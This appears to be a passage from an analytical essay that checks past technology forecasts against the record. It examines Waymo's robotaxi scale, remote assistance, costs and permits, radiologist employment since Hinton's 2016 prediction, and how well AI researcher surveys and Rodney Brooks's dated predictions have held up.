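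A shortage of cars doesn't seem to explain the dip. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter, 18% more than in the second, while rides fell 3%. The share of miles with no rider aboard rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown ahead of demand, that Waymo may have been preparing new areas, or that the cars were badly distributed while freeway access was returning. The CPUC figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

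New cities also add few rides at first. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, reproduces Bloomberg's estimates for the start of September: more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens each in Denver and San Antonio. The whole fleet was about 4,000 cars. The increase from 13 cities to 15 therefore overstates the service's growth.

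Waymo is still small compared with ordinary ride-hailing. Lyft reported 828 million rides in 2024, or about 16 million a week, nearly all in the United States. Uber is roughly three times as large there, which suggests a combined total of around 60 million rides a week. Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides would be a little under 1% of that.

### How remote assistance works

Waymo's cars drive themselves, but they sometimes send a person a request for help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) and the company's filings together describe roughly the following process.

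1. The car meets something its software can't settle with enough confidence, such as a traffic signal that may be dark.
2. It sends a specific question to a remote assistance agent. Agents don't watch the cars continuously, so nothing happens at their end until a car asks.
3. The agent answers, and the software can use the advice or reject it. The signal takes about 150 milliseconds each way to an American centre and 250 to one abroad.
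4. If the car has stopped at a junction to ask for confirmation, it waits there for the answer.
5. If advice isn't enough, or there has been a crash, Waymo's Event Response Team takes over. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only this team, which works in the United States, can move a stopped vehicle remotely. Otherwise somebody has to go and fetch it.

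Waymo published staffing figures in February 2026, two weeks after Senator Edward Markey questioned it and six other companies about remote workers. Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles. Half the agents were in Arizona and Michigan, and half were in the Philippines. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the other six companies used overseas staff.

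Hubbard counts 161,824 stops with remote assistance in the California data for the third quarter, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. At that rate, a passenger on an average ride of 4.25 miles has about a 2% chance of such a stop. The true number of requests for help is probably higher, because the state's definition covers only stops of two minutes or more. But some of the help may be unnecessary, since Waymo says it can't always tell whether a car would have moved off without it.

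### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send an agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) described the incident to the CPUC.

The first traffic signals failed around noon, and the cars coped for several hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began returning cars to the depot because of power failures at its own facilities. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests from cars to remote agents rose far above normal. Agents took longer to answer, and some cars waited at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park or recall the cars.

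Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes for which the software recorded a need for outside help, though not all of these were at dark signals. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and staff had to retrieve it after the others. That day the cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, according to a Waymo statement that Stanford CIS quotes.

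City records show how the robotaxis affected emergency services during the power cut. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, summarising a Fast Company investigation, reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the line. One robotaxi delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another held up firefighters on their way to the burning substation that had caused the power cut. According to the article, Waymo stopped the service after the mayor messaged its co-chief executive to demand it, but in its filing Waymo attributes the decision to conditions on the streets.

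The cars could drive through a junction where the traffic lights were out, but the service depended on them not all asking remote staff for confirmation at once. As an invented example, suppose each car asks one question an hour and each answer takes a minute. Then 3,000 cars keep 50 agents busy, and a staff of 70 is enough. But if 829 cars in a power cut each ask a question every five minutes, those cars alone need 166 agents. The average number of vehicles per agent is therefore a poor guide to how many agents an emergency requires.

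Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in such requests. It can also mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer of them. Both are sensible preparations for another power cut, though an earthquake or an evacuation could produce a surge of different requests.

### What a ride costs

A simple formula shows how remote work affects the price of a ride:

cost per ride = (C + O + H × W / k) / r

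C is the daily cost of owning a vehicle, and O is its other daily costs (charging, cleaning, repairs, insurance and depots). H is the hours per day that remote staff are on duty, W is the hourly cost of one remote worker, k is the number of vehicles per remote worker, and r is the number of paid rides per vehicle per day.

Waymo's February figures give a k of 3,000 / 70, or about 43, and an r of about 19. Waymo doesn't publish the other numbers, so the hourly cost of $30 for a remote worker used here is invented. If somebody is on duty around the clock, remote assistance adds this much to the cost of each ride:

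| Vehicles per remote worker | Remote assistance cost per ride |
|---|---|
| 1 | $37.80 |
| 5 | $7.56 |
| 10 | $3.78 |
| 43 | $0.88 |
| 100 | $0.38 |

A company that needs one remote worker per vehicle saves little by removing the driver. At Waymo's ratio of about 43 vehicles per agent, most of that labor cost is gone, and doubling the ratio would save only about 44 cents more per ride. The real ratio is lower, because some of the 3,000 vehicles are always charging or under repair, and the 70 agents don't include the people who clean the cars, retrieve them or answer riders' questions.

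The vehicle's cost now matters more. If a robotaxi with its sensors costs $100,000 (also an invented figure) and lasts five years, it adds $2.88 to each ride at 19 rides a day and $5.48 at ten. Waymo therefore has good reason to worry about empty miles, which bring in no fares but still wear out the car and create remote work, since cars stop for help about as often per mile as before. The formula leaves out what the city pays when its dispatchers and firefighters deal with a stuck car.

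Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, doesn't publish separate accounts for it. Hong reports that Other Bets, the division that includes Waymo and several other businesses, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Waymo gave roughly 6.5 million rides in that time, so the loss would be about $315 a ride if all of it were Waymo's. This overstates the loss on a typical ride, because the division also pays for research, new cities and its other businesses. But Waymo still needs outside money to grow. It raised $16 billion in February, at a valuation of $126 billion, and borrowed another $5 billion in October.

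### Permits and freeways

In California, a robotaxi company needs permission from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where its cars may drive, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides where they may carry paying passengers. Airports require separate permits.

The DMV approved a much larger area for Waymo, including San Diego, on 21 November 2025 (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, 2025). Almost nine months later, in mid-August 2026, the CPUC approved Waymo's extension across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*, 2026). Waymo launched in San Diego on 1 September, so the CPUC's approval seems to have been the last obstacle there. Waiting for it probably caused only a short delay, because Waymo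 had been planning to open in mid-2026.

Texas has allowed driverless cars since 2017. The state's permissive rules are one reason Waymo and Tesla started in Austin, according to Kara Kockelman, a civil engineering professor quoted in KEDT's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). New rules in 2026 require companies to register and to prepare emergency plans with local police. Even with easy permits, service has not always been steady. Waymo began carrying a limited number of riders in San Antonio at the start of 2026, then recalled its vehicles in May after floodwater swept one off a road.

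A company can have to withdraw a service it has already launched, as Waymo did with freeway rides. It started them in California in November 2025. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026) reports that in May 2026 it withdrew from freeways in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami to improve how its cars handled construction zones. It began returning to freeways at the end of July, but on 5 November three of its cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

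On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere else. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo must show its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before the DMV will reconsider. The ban came six days after the first of the construction zone incidents. Regulators can restrict a permit after granting it, and a forecast that considers only the initial approval misses this risk.

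### Tesla, the companies that closed, and China

When Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, a safety monitor employed by the company sat in the front passenger seat and could stop the car. In the San Francisco area, Tesla employees sat in the driver's seat. Tesla started giving some Austin rides without a monitor in January 2026. KEDT reports that Tesla now offers driverless rides in Texas and Florida, and that its registered fleet in Texas grew from 42 vehicles in May 2026 to more than 1,500 in November.

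Registration doesn't show how many of those cars carry passengers or how often. People can also easily mistake the start of a monitored service for the start of a driverless one. A monitor in every car sets k to 1 in the cost formula, so the company saves nothing on labour, and it is still testing the software. Waymo has asked the CPUC to forbid companies from calling a service "driverless" or "robotaxi" when a human driver has to supervise it. The rule would suit Waymo, but it draws the same distinction that separates level 2 from level 4.

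Argo AI lost its main backers in October 2022, when Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it. Ford had chosen the company to develop the software for its self-driving cars, and it wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were still a long way off. His statement is the best available explanation of why Ford gave up on the goal it had set for 2021, and it concerns profit as much as driving ability.

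General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. Unlike Argo, Cruise had already carried paying passengers without a driver, but GM still withdrew its funding, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The pedestrian accident and the lost permits had made both problems worse.

Chinese companies have reached a similar scale to Waymo's. Baidu said its Apollo Go service was giving 250,000 driverless rides a week at the end of October 2025. At that time, Waymo was giving more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles, or about 230,000 a week. Two smaller Chinese companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, each had roughly a thousand robotaxis around the end of 2025.

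Baidu says its RT6 robotaxi costs about $28,000. Spread over five years at 19 rides a day, that is about 80 cents a ride, compared with $2.88 for the $100,000 car. If Chinese robotaxis prove as safe and durable as Waymo's, cheaper vehicles could speed up the rollout without any advance in AI. But the companies report their own ride counts, and outsiders have much less crash data on them than on Waymo.

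### Brooks's four time scales

Brooks argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that people make bad forecasts because they jump between processes that run at very different speeds.

| Process | Brooks's estimate | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Research, up to a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes far more | Freeway demonstration near Munich by 1987; the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge made the idea seem practical |
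| Publicity | Can take over within months, then fade | Wave of forecasts from 2015 to 2017 |
| Deployment at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Public driverless service since 2020; about 4,000 Waymo cars in 2026 |
| Change to the whole economy | Over 50 years of deployment at scale | Not yet visible |

The first two rows fit well. Twenty years passed between the Munich demonstration and the DARPA race, and the 2016 forecasts came when publicity was far ahead of deployment. Zimmer, for example, expected a fleet that barely existed to handle most of Lyft's rides within five years.

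Deployment is harder to judge because it is only six years old if it began in 2020. If robotaxis had to supply 60 million rides a week, about as many as American ride-hailing does now, they would need 120 times Waymo's present number, or almost seven doublings. Those doublings would take less than four years at the pace of 2024 to early 2026. At one doubling every two years, they would take about 14 years, for a total deployment time of 20 years. Brooks's estimate is therefore compatible with growth much slower than Waymo achieved up to March 2026 and somewhat faster than it has reported since.

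The faster path looks difficult because it would need so many cars. At Waymo's present 125 rides per car per week, 60 million rides a week would take about 480,000 vehicles. At $100,000 each, they would cost $48 billion, three times what Waymo raised in February, not counting depots.

Brooks's scales have weaknesses as a forecasting tool. He doesn't define when one process ends and the next begins, so a supporter can move the starting date to fit the result. He also picks his own examples. TechCentral.ie reports that Google's Gemini app reached a billion users within a few years of its launch, which is hard to reconcile with 20 years for software. Brooks could answer that downloading an app is different from reorganising a business around it. When a reader suggested that these cycles might be getting shorter, he dismissed the idea as the "this time is different" mistake, without offering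 a measurement.

He also writes that Waymo has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, which is wrong, or at least misleading, because that is close to its whole national fleet. Correcting the number would strengthen his point that the service is tiny compared with the number of cars on the road.

### Whether a service with remote help counts

There is a strong case for counting Waymo's robotaxis as the kind of service Ford forecast. Ford promised level 4 cars in a ride-hailing service, and level 4 allows a car to send questions to a person elsewhere. Waymo's remote agents don't steer, and each serves about 43 vehicles. Passengers get the driverless ride Ford described, although Ford expected to provide it itself by 2021.

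Someone who took "fully autonomous" to mean that the car needs nobody could reasonably exclude a robotaxi that relies on remote staff. A robotaxi that waits at a dark junction for their answer protects its passenger but blocks the road, and without them it might stay there. Brooks had a milder problem in San Francisco, where his Waymo dropped him somewhere other than his house even though he had spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

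The stricter reading matters most for Musk's forecast, which was about a car people would buy. Waymo can limit where its cars go and staff a call centre to help them when they get stuck. A car that a family takes across the country would have to fail much less often or have a support service that covers every road.

The argument about remote help doesn't affect whether the predictions about scale came true. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025. Even if all of them count as fully autonomous, that is 1.5% of the billion driverless rides that Castor's Lyft slides forecast for the year.

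## Why the number of radiologists rose

Hospitals have bought AI programs for a decade, and they employ more radiologists than they did when Hinton spoke in 2016. The increase doesn't by itself show how good the programs are, because the number of radiologists also depends on how many scans doctors order, who is allowed to sign a report, and how many trainees hospitals took on years earlier.

### The labour record

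The number of American radiologists has risen, though counts differ. The American College of Radiology (ACR) found 17.3% more in 2023 than in 2014. A study by Yale's Ajay Malhotra and colleagues counted 38,306 in practice in 2022, 12% more than in 2010, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*. Most of that increase only matched population growth, so the number of radiologists per 100,000 Americans rose by about 4%, from 11.1 to 11.5.

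Training places grew faster, by about 33% between 2010 and 2025. Programs offered 1,478 places in 2026, 5% more than in 2025, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026), and filled nearly 98% of them, according to figures in AuntMinnie (2026). But the number of applicants in diagnostic radiology has fallen by 15.5% since 2023, according to APDR, the association of radiology program directors. There were still 1,741 applicants in 2026 for the 1,083 diagnostic places that start in the second year after medical school, the usual point of entry.

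Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that radiologists' pay averaged $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, and that employers were advertising 7,469 jobs in May 2026. About a fifth of those jobs had been open for more than 60 days. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* gives an average of $520,000, probably for 2024, which was 48% above the 2015 figure. Inflation accounts for most of that increase.

Pay and vacancies are better evidence about AI than the headcount, because the headcount changes slowly. A doctor who began radiology training in 2016 started practising in about 2021 or 2022, so most of the growth up to 2022 came from decisions that hospitals made before Hinton's remark. Employers can change pay within a year. If programs had taken over much of the work, employers would probably not be raising salaries and leaving posts open for months.

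Britain has a similar record. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, to which every department replied, counts the equivalent of 4,396 full-time consultants, after average growth of 3.9% a year since 2020. The College, which campaigns for more posts, estimates that safe care requires 2,313 more doctors, a shortfall of 32%. Hospitals haven't funded all of those posts, and 38% of departments had a recruitment freeze in 2025.

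### The Mayo Clinic

Journalists often cite the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. Stempniak's *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the clinic's radiology staff has grown by 55% since 2016, to 400, while it has brought more than 250 AI models into use, mostly in radiology and cardiology. One AI tool saves one Mayo radiologist 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon*.

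Mayo shows that a department can use AI heavily and still grow, but it is not representative of the whole profession, because its staff grew about three times as fast as the national workforce. A famous hospital can draw patients and doctors away from others. American radiology has also been consolidating. The ACR finds that the number of practices with radiologists fell by 14.7% from 2014 to 2023 while the number of radiologists rose, so many of the remaining practices grew for reasons unrelated to AI.

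### Scans multiplied by hours

The amount of work can be written as

labour needed = scans × hours per scan

where the hours include everything radiologists do, spread over all the scans. Suppose that AI cuts the hours per scan by 20% and that doctors order 30% more scans. Then 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04, and hospitals need 4% more labour than before. A 20% saving disappears once scans rise by 25%, and a 50% saving once they double.

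A program that speeds up reading scans saves time only on that part of a radiologist's job. If reading takes up a share s of the job and AI shortens it by a fraction c, hours per scan fall by only a fraction s × c. The saving therefore depends on s, and estimates of s vary widely.

The common claim that radiologists spend a third of their time reading scans comes from a small, old study. According to Diagnostic Imaging, an observer followed 14 radiologists in three Canadian hospitals for about 154 hours in late 2012. The radiologists spent 36.4% of their time interpreting images. They spent another 12.7% setting protocols for scans and 43.8% on other work, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images*. One reader of Mousa's article objects that many radiologists now work from home and do little besides read scans.

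The British census gives a share of 48%. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (Langlotz, 2025) averages the Canadian study with another to get 67%, but this figure includes procedures as well as reading. The paper also tries 80%, because both studies over-represent teaching hospitals. If scans rise by 30% and all other work rises with them, the labour needed changes as follows.

| Share of time spent reading | AI shortens reading by 20% | AI does all the reading |
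|---|---|---|
| 36% | 21% more | 17% less |
| 48% | 18% more | 32% less |
| 67% | 13% more | 57% less |
| 80% | 9% more | 74% less |

Modest help with reading doesn't shrink the profession at any of these shares. But if a machine could do all the reading, the effect would depend heavily on which estimate is right. If reading is 36% of the work, Hinton's advice would have been wrong even if his forecast had come true. If it is 80%, hospitals would need only about a quarter of the labour, and it would have been sensible to stop most training.

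Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, predicts from a task-by-task analysis of the job that AI will cut radiologists' hours by 33% within five years, with a range of 14% to 49%. Most of the reduction would come from programs that draft reports and from leaving half of all mammograms and 40% of X-rays to AI alone. He based many of his inputs on his own judgement because nobody has measured these effects.

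Langlotz expects growth in scans to more than offset the 33% of labour he estimates AI will save, but his central figures imply that the labour needed would fall by about 5%. He notes that CT, MRI and similar scans nearly doubled in a decade, which is about 41% growth in five years, and 0.67 × 1.41 is about 0.95. With a shortage of radiologists, a drop that small need not eliminate any jobs, and he thinks 33% is probably on the high side because hospitals won't adopt everything. Still, scan growth would more than offset the saving only if AI saved less labour than his main estimate or scans grew faster than they have.

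### Why doctors order more scans

An ageing population needs more scans whether or not a machine can read them, so growth in radiology jobs that comes from ageing is not evidence about AI. Measuring AI's effect would require comparing the number of radiologists with the number hospitals would have needed without AI, which nobody can observe.

Ageing can't explain all the growth, however. The College reports that CT scans ordered from emergency departments doubled between 2016/17 and 2023/24, while visits to those departments per 100,000 people stayed level. Patients may have become somewhat older and sicker, but hardly enough to double the scans in seven years. Doctors must be scanning many patients they would once have examined and sent home. The College blames new guidelines, less willingness to take risks, and scans that take the place of a physical examination or a senior doctor's opinion.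 American researchers likewise write in AuntMinnie's *ACR/RBMA workforce survey* that examinations per patient have "exploded".

Some of this could be the Jevons paradox, where making something cheaper or quicker leads people to use so much more of it that total spending rises. Mousa cites the switch from film to digital images in the early 2000s as a precedent. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. Mousa reports that the typical wait for an emergency patient's X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38 over the same period. No radiologists lost their jobs, and Americans with insurance had 60% more imaging per person in 2008 than in 2000. Scanners were also getting faster, so digital reading can't explain all of the increase in imaging.

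The same argument doesn't work well for AI since 2016, because AI can only increase demand this way if it makes reading images cheaper, and in Britain it mostly hasn't. The College found that 58% of departments use AI to help interpret images. Of those, 13% said it had reduced their workload, 15% said it had increased it, and nearly three quarters noticed no change. Radiologists have to check the program's findings and explain in the report when they disagree. The answers are department heads' impressions over twelve months, and some of the tools were new, but the department heads would probably have noticed a 20% reduction in workload.

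AI may also have added to demand by making scanners faster. In the census, more departments said AI for taking images had increased their workload than said it had reduced it, and the College suggests that quicker scanning leaves more images to read. Report-drafting programs, on which Langlotz's forecast largely depends, had the best results, but only 11% of departments used them, and only 24% of those reported less work.

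In Britain, complex scans increased by 5.9% a year from 2020 to 2025 and consultant radiologists by 3.9%, so each consultant had about 10% more scans at the end. This doesn't show that radiologists became more productive, because hospitals paid people to do the extra reading through overtime, temporary posts and outside companies. Hospital spending on these doubled between 2021 and 2025, to £362 million, and department heads estimate that their own staff report only 62% of CT scans within contracted hours.

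### Liability and payment

In the United States, a hospital that let a program read scans without a doctor would have trouble insuring it and getting paid. Diagnostic errors account for roughly a third of American malpractice payouts. Mousa reports that insurers fear software more than doctors because one fault can harm many patients at once, and that standard contracts now often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed. One insurer sells an "Absolute AI Exclusion". The maker of LumineticsCore, an autonomous eye-screening program, avoids this problem by promising to pay for the program's errors if the clinic follows the instructions exactly.

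Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. A hospital that replaced the physician with AI would therefore save a salary but lose those insurers' payment for the scan.

Payment rules can also spread a program that doesn't work. In 2001 Medicare began paying radiologists an extra $7 for each screening mammogram they read with an earlier kind of detection software. By 2010 radiologists used it for about 74% of American mammograms. In a study of 43 clinics, the seven that adopted such software carried out 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018. How widely a program is used is therefore weak evidence of whether it helps.

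These rules explain why hospitals keep a radiologist in the process, but not why doctors order more scans. American payment rules also can't explain why the number of radiologists rose in Britain. The data can't show how much of hospitals' continued need for radiologists comes from the rules and how much from the programs' limits. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks the rules matter most. "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," he says. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* opens with that quotation and goes on to disagree with him. The dispute can be settled only where regulators let software report some scans without a radiologist, as Vara's European certificate now allows for mammograms that look normal.

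### The projection to 2055

The ACR's research institute has projected the supply of radiologists and the demand for scans over the next three decades. *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055*, by Christensen, Parikh and colleagues, bases its estimates on the number of training places and the rate at which radiologists leave the workforce. The number of radiologists would rise by about 26%, from 37,482 in 2023 to 47,119 in 2055, according to HealthDay's *Current Radiologist Shortage Projected to Persist to 2055*. If training places keep growing, it would reach 52,591. A more cautious projection, which assumes that radiologists keep leaving as fast as they have since the pandemic, puts growth at 21%. The share leaving each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022.

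In *Projected US Imaging Utilization, 2025 to 2055*, Christensen, Drake and colleagues estimate future demand from population forecasts, age, sex, type of insurance and recent imaging use. They project that imaging will grow by 17% to 27% over that period, depending on the type of scan, so today's shortage of radiologists would not change much.

Neither study lists AI among its inputs. If AI cut hours per scan by Langlotz's 33%, a 27% rise in scans would leave 15% less work for 26% more radiologists, a large surplus. The demand figure also looks low, since 27% over 30 years is only 0.8% a year, while Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Small changes in these assumptions turn a shortage into a surplus, so radiologists have good reason to doubt the projection, as some did in Radiology Business' *Radiologists skeptical of projections that rad shortages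 will persist into 2055*.

### Hinton's revision and Gans's distinction

In 2025, Hinton said he had been wrong about timing but not direction. He now expects physicians and AI to interpret scans together, which will make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient". That forecast is reasonable and similar to Langlotz's, but its direction differs from Hinton's position in 2016, when he predicted that AI would do better than radiologists and said students should stay out of the field. Greater efficiency could mean fewer radiologists or more scans, and Hinton doesn't say which he expects. Without a new date, his claim about timing can't be checked either.

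The evidence here supports Gans's distinction between Hinton's forecast and his advice. The forecast concerned one part of the hours spent per scan. The advice also depended on how much of the job is reading, how much the number of scans would grow, and the rules on liability and payment. *Prediction Machines*, which Gans wrote with colleagues soon after hearing Hinton, listed five tasks that would remain for people: choosing the image, using images during procedures, interpreting the program's output, training programs on new equipment, and overruling the programs. The book left open whether radiologists would do these tasks.

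Gans is less convincing when he compares radiologists to the canary in a coal mine. He argues that if the canary is alive, the air is probably safe, so other workers should worry less about AI. But the survival of radiologists' jobs is reassuring only if those jobs have been exposed to AI. They hardly have been so far, since most British departments have noticed no change in their workload.

### What following the advice would have cost

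American radiology residency programs offered about 1,100 places in 2010 and 1,449 in 2025. If they had stopped admitting residents in 2016, the supply of new graduates would have stopped around 2022. By the end of 2026, five classes would be missing, or at least 5,500 radiologists, about 15% of the 2023 workforce. Hospitals would also have lost the work that residents do during training. Even if the programs had reopened in 2026, they would have produced no graduates until about 2032, and the gap would have doubled by then.

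This would have harmed patients. About four fifths of British department heads already know of patients whose condition worsened because radiology staff shortages caused delays.

Training too many radiologists also does harm, and Hinton was right that people should worry about it early. If 2.5% leave each year and nobody joins, the workforce takes more than eleven years to shrink by a quarter. Because careers are so long, the profession can't wait until the machines arrive to adjust. But it could have kept the number of training places level while watching for evidence, which would have been a much less harmful mistake than closing the programs.

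### What would count as the start of replacement

The number of radiologists will be one of the last figures to change. Replacement would begin when radiologists' hours per scan fall clearly without more missed diagnoses, and when scans that no radiologist has read become a measurable share of the total. In Britain, the outside companies that report about 28% of CT scans would probably lose work before hospital consultants do, so a fall in spending on those companies while scans keep increasing would be an early sign. In the United States, Medicare might start paying for readings without a physician, or insurers might start covering them. After that, radiologists' vacancies and pay should fall even as scans increase.

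The recent drop in applicants isn't such a sign, because students choose a specialty years before they practise it, and some may have believed the forecasts.

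## How often such forecasts fail, and which failures are remembered

Hinton's, Musk's and Ford's forecasts are famous because they failed, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail. Measuring that requires a collection of forecasts recorded in advance and kept whether or not they came true. Two such collections go back far enough to be useful: the surveys of AI researchers that began in 2016 and the dated predictions that Rodney Brooks published on 1 January 2018.

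### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first round, which drew answers from 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey asked when 32 milestones would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could reach them within a year if it chose to. The answers therefore forecast when AI could do a task rather than when people would use it. Grace and colleagues averaged the answers for each milestone and took the year in which the average chance reached 50%.

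| Milestone | Date from the 2016 survey | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee | 2022 | Apparently not met |
| Write simple algorithms in Python from a description and examples | 2024 | Met early |
| Write a high-school essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | Met early |
| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person | 2027 | Not yet due |
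| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | Almost certainly met |
| Routinely prove new theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2059 | Close, if recent claims hold up |

The surveyed experts expected AI to fold laundry 28 years before it succeeded at the Putnam mathematics competition, but success at the Putnam came first. In September 2026, Figure still allowed its robot three minutes per towel, and the robot folded all four towels in only 62% of trials. A laboratory might do better with a machine built only to fold shirts, so nobody can rule out that the laundry milestone was "feasible" in the survey's sense.

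Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked all 32 milestones in February 2023. He judged that AI had reached 10 of them, while the experts' probabilities implied about 9. He also calculated their Brier score, which is the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the probability given to an event and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.19, or 0.21 in another version of the analysis. Making all their waiting times one and a half times longer or shorter gave worse scores. Overall, then, they were neither too hopeful nor too gloomy.

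The experts' forecasts were a modest success. When Levermore shuffled the dates among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31, so the experts knew something about which milestones would come first. But someone who gave every milestone the same 31% chance, the share AI had actually reached, would have scored about 0.21. The experts' detailed answers hardly improved on that score, though nobody could have known the share in 2016.

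Their errors also roughly cancelled out. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than they expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in robotics and playing games. The games show that progress can also be slow on tasks that aren't physical. Levermore could count only public results, though, and laboratories that have lost interest in a task on the list, such as playing Angry Birds, may never publish any.

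### How the dates moved

Researchers in later surveys still expected robots to master the physical tasks soon. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate 2019 survey in which researchers gave forecasts for several of the same milestones. Their median estimate of the chance of success within ten years was 55% for laundry, 58% for assembling any LEGO set and 50% for human-level translation. These figures are rough because each rests on only 16 to 22 answers, but the researchers evidently didn't expect the physical tasks to take much longer than translation.

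Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Compared with the 2022 survey, the forecast dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 original milestones and later for 11, with an average change of one year earlier. Respondents still expected the laundry milestone in less than ten years, although the date forecast in 2016 had already passed.

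The 2023 survey added new milestones, including wiring a new house. The experts expected a robot to be able to do this in 17 years, or about 2040. They expected AI to take longer to produce publishable theorems (22 years) or solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics (27 years).

According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), experts in the next survey, in December 2024, expected the unsolved problem to be solved in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous math problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Todd notes that full validation could take several years. If the proof is validated, the experts' date was about 28 years too late.

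All these dates depend heavily on the wording of the question. In 2023, half the researchers gave the year by which they thought an event had a 50% chance of happening, and the other half gave the chance that it would happen by certain years. For machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, the first wording produced a forecast of 17 years and the second 34. Whether a milestone looks late can therefore depend on which wording was used.

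The experts also gave very different dates for tasks and occupations. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that their date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2061 in the first survey to 2042 in the fourth. Their date for machines that could take over every occupation was 2098, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in 2023 and can't explain it, but they suggest that the word "occupation" may have made people think of physical work, or of actual adoption, which the question told them to ignore. If so, the experts considered these obstacles only when the question's wording reminded them.

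### Brooks's predictions of 2018

Brooks made predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. Most took one of three forms: "no earlier than" a certain year, "by" a certain year, or "not in my lifetime", which means not before 2050. He has graded them every January since, without changing the original wording. In January 2026 he concluded that the predictions had held up well, "though overall I was a little too optimistic".

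In the middle of 2026, Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, settled seven more, some of them 18 months before their dates. That left 19 open. These are some of the predictions about cars and robots:

| Prediction | Date | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | No earlier than 2021 | Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
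| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo in 15 metropolitan areas by October |
| Driverless taxis between any two points in part of a major US city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo does this, if remote help is allowed |
| Electric cars make up 30% of US car sales | No earlier than 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| Robots that help elderly people with several physical tasks | No earlier than 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one, in Brooks's judgement |
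| Dexterous robot hands generally available | No earlier than 2030, by 2040 | Open |

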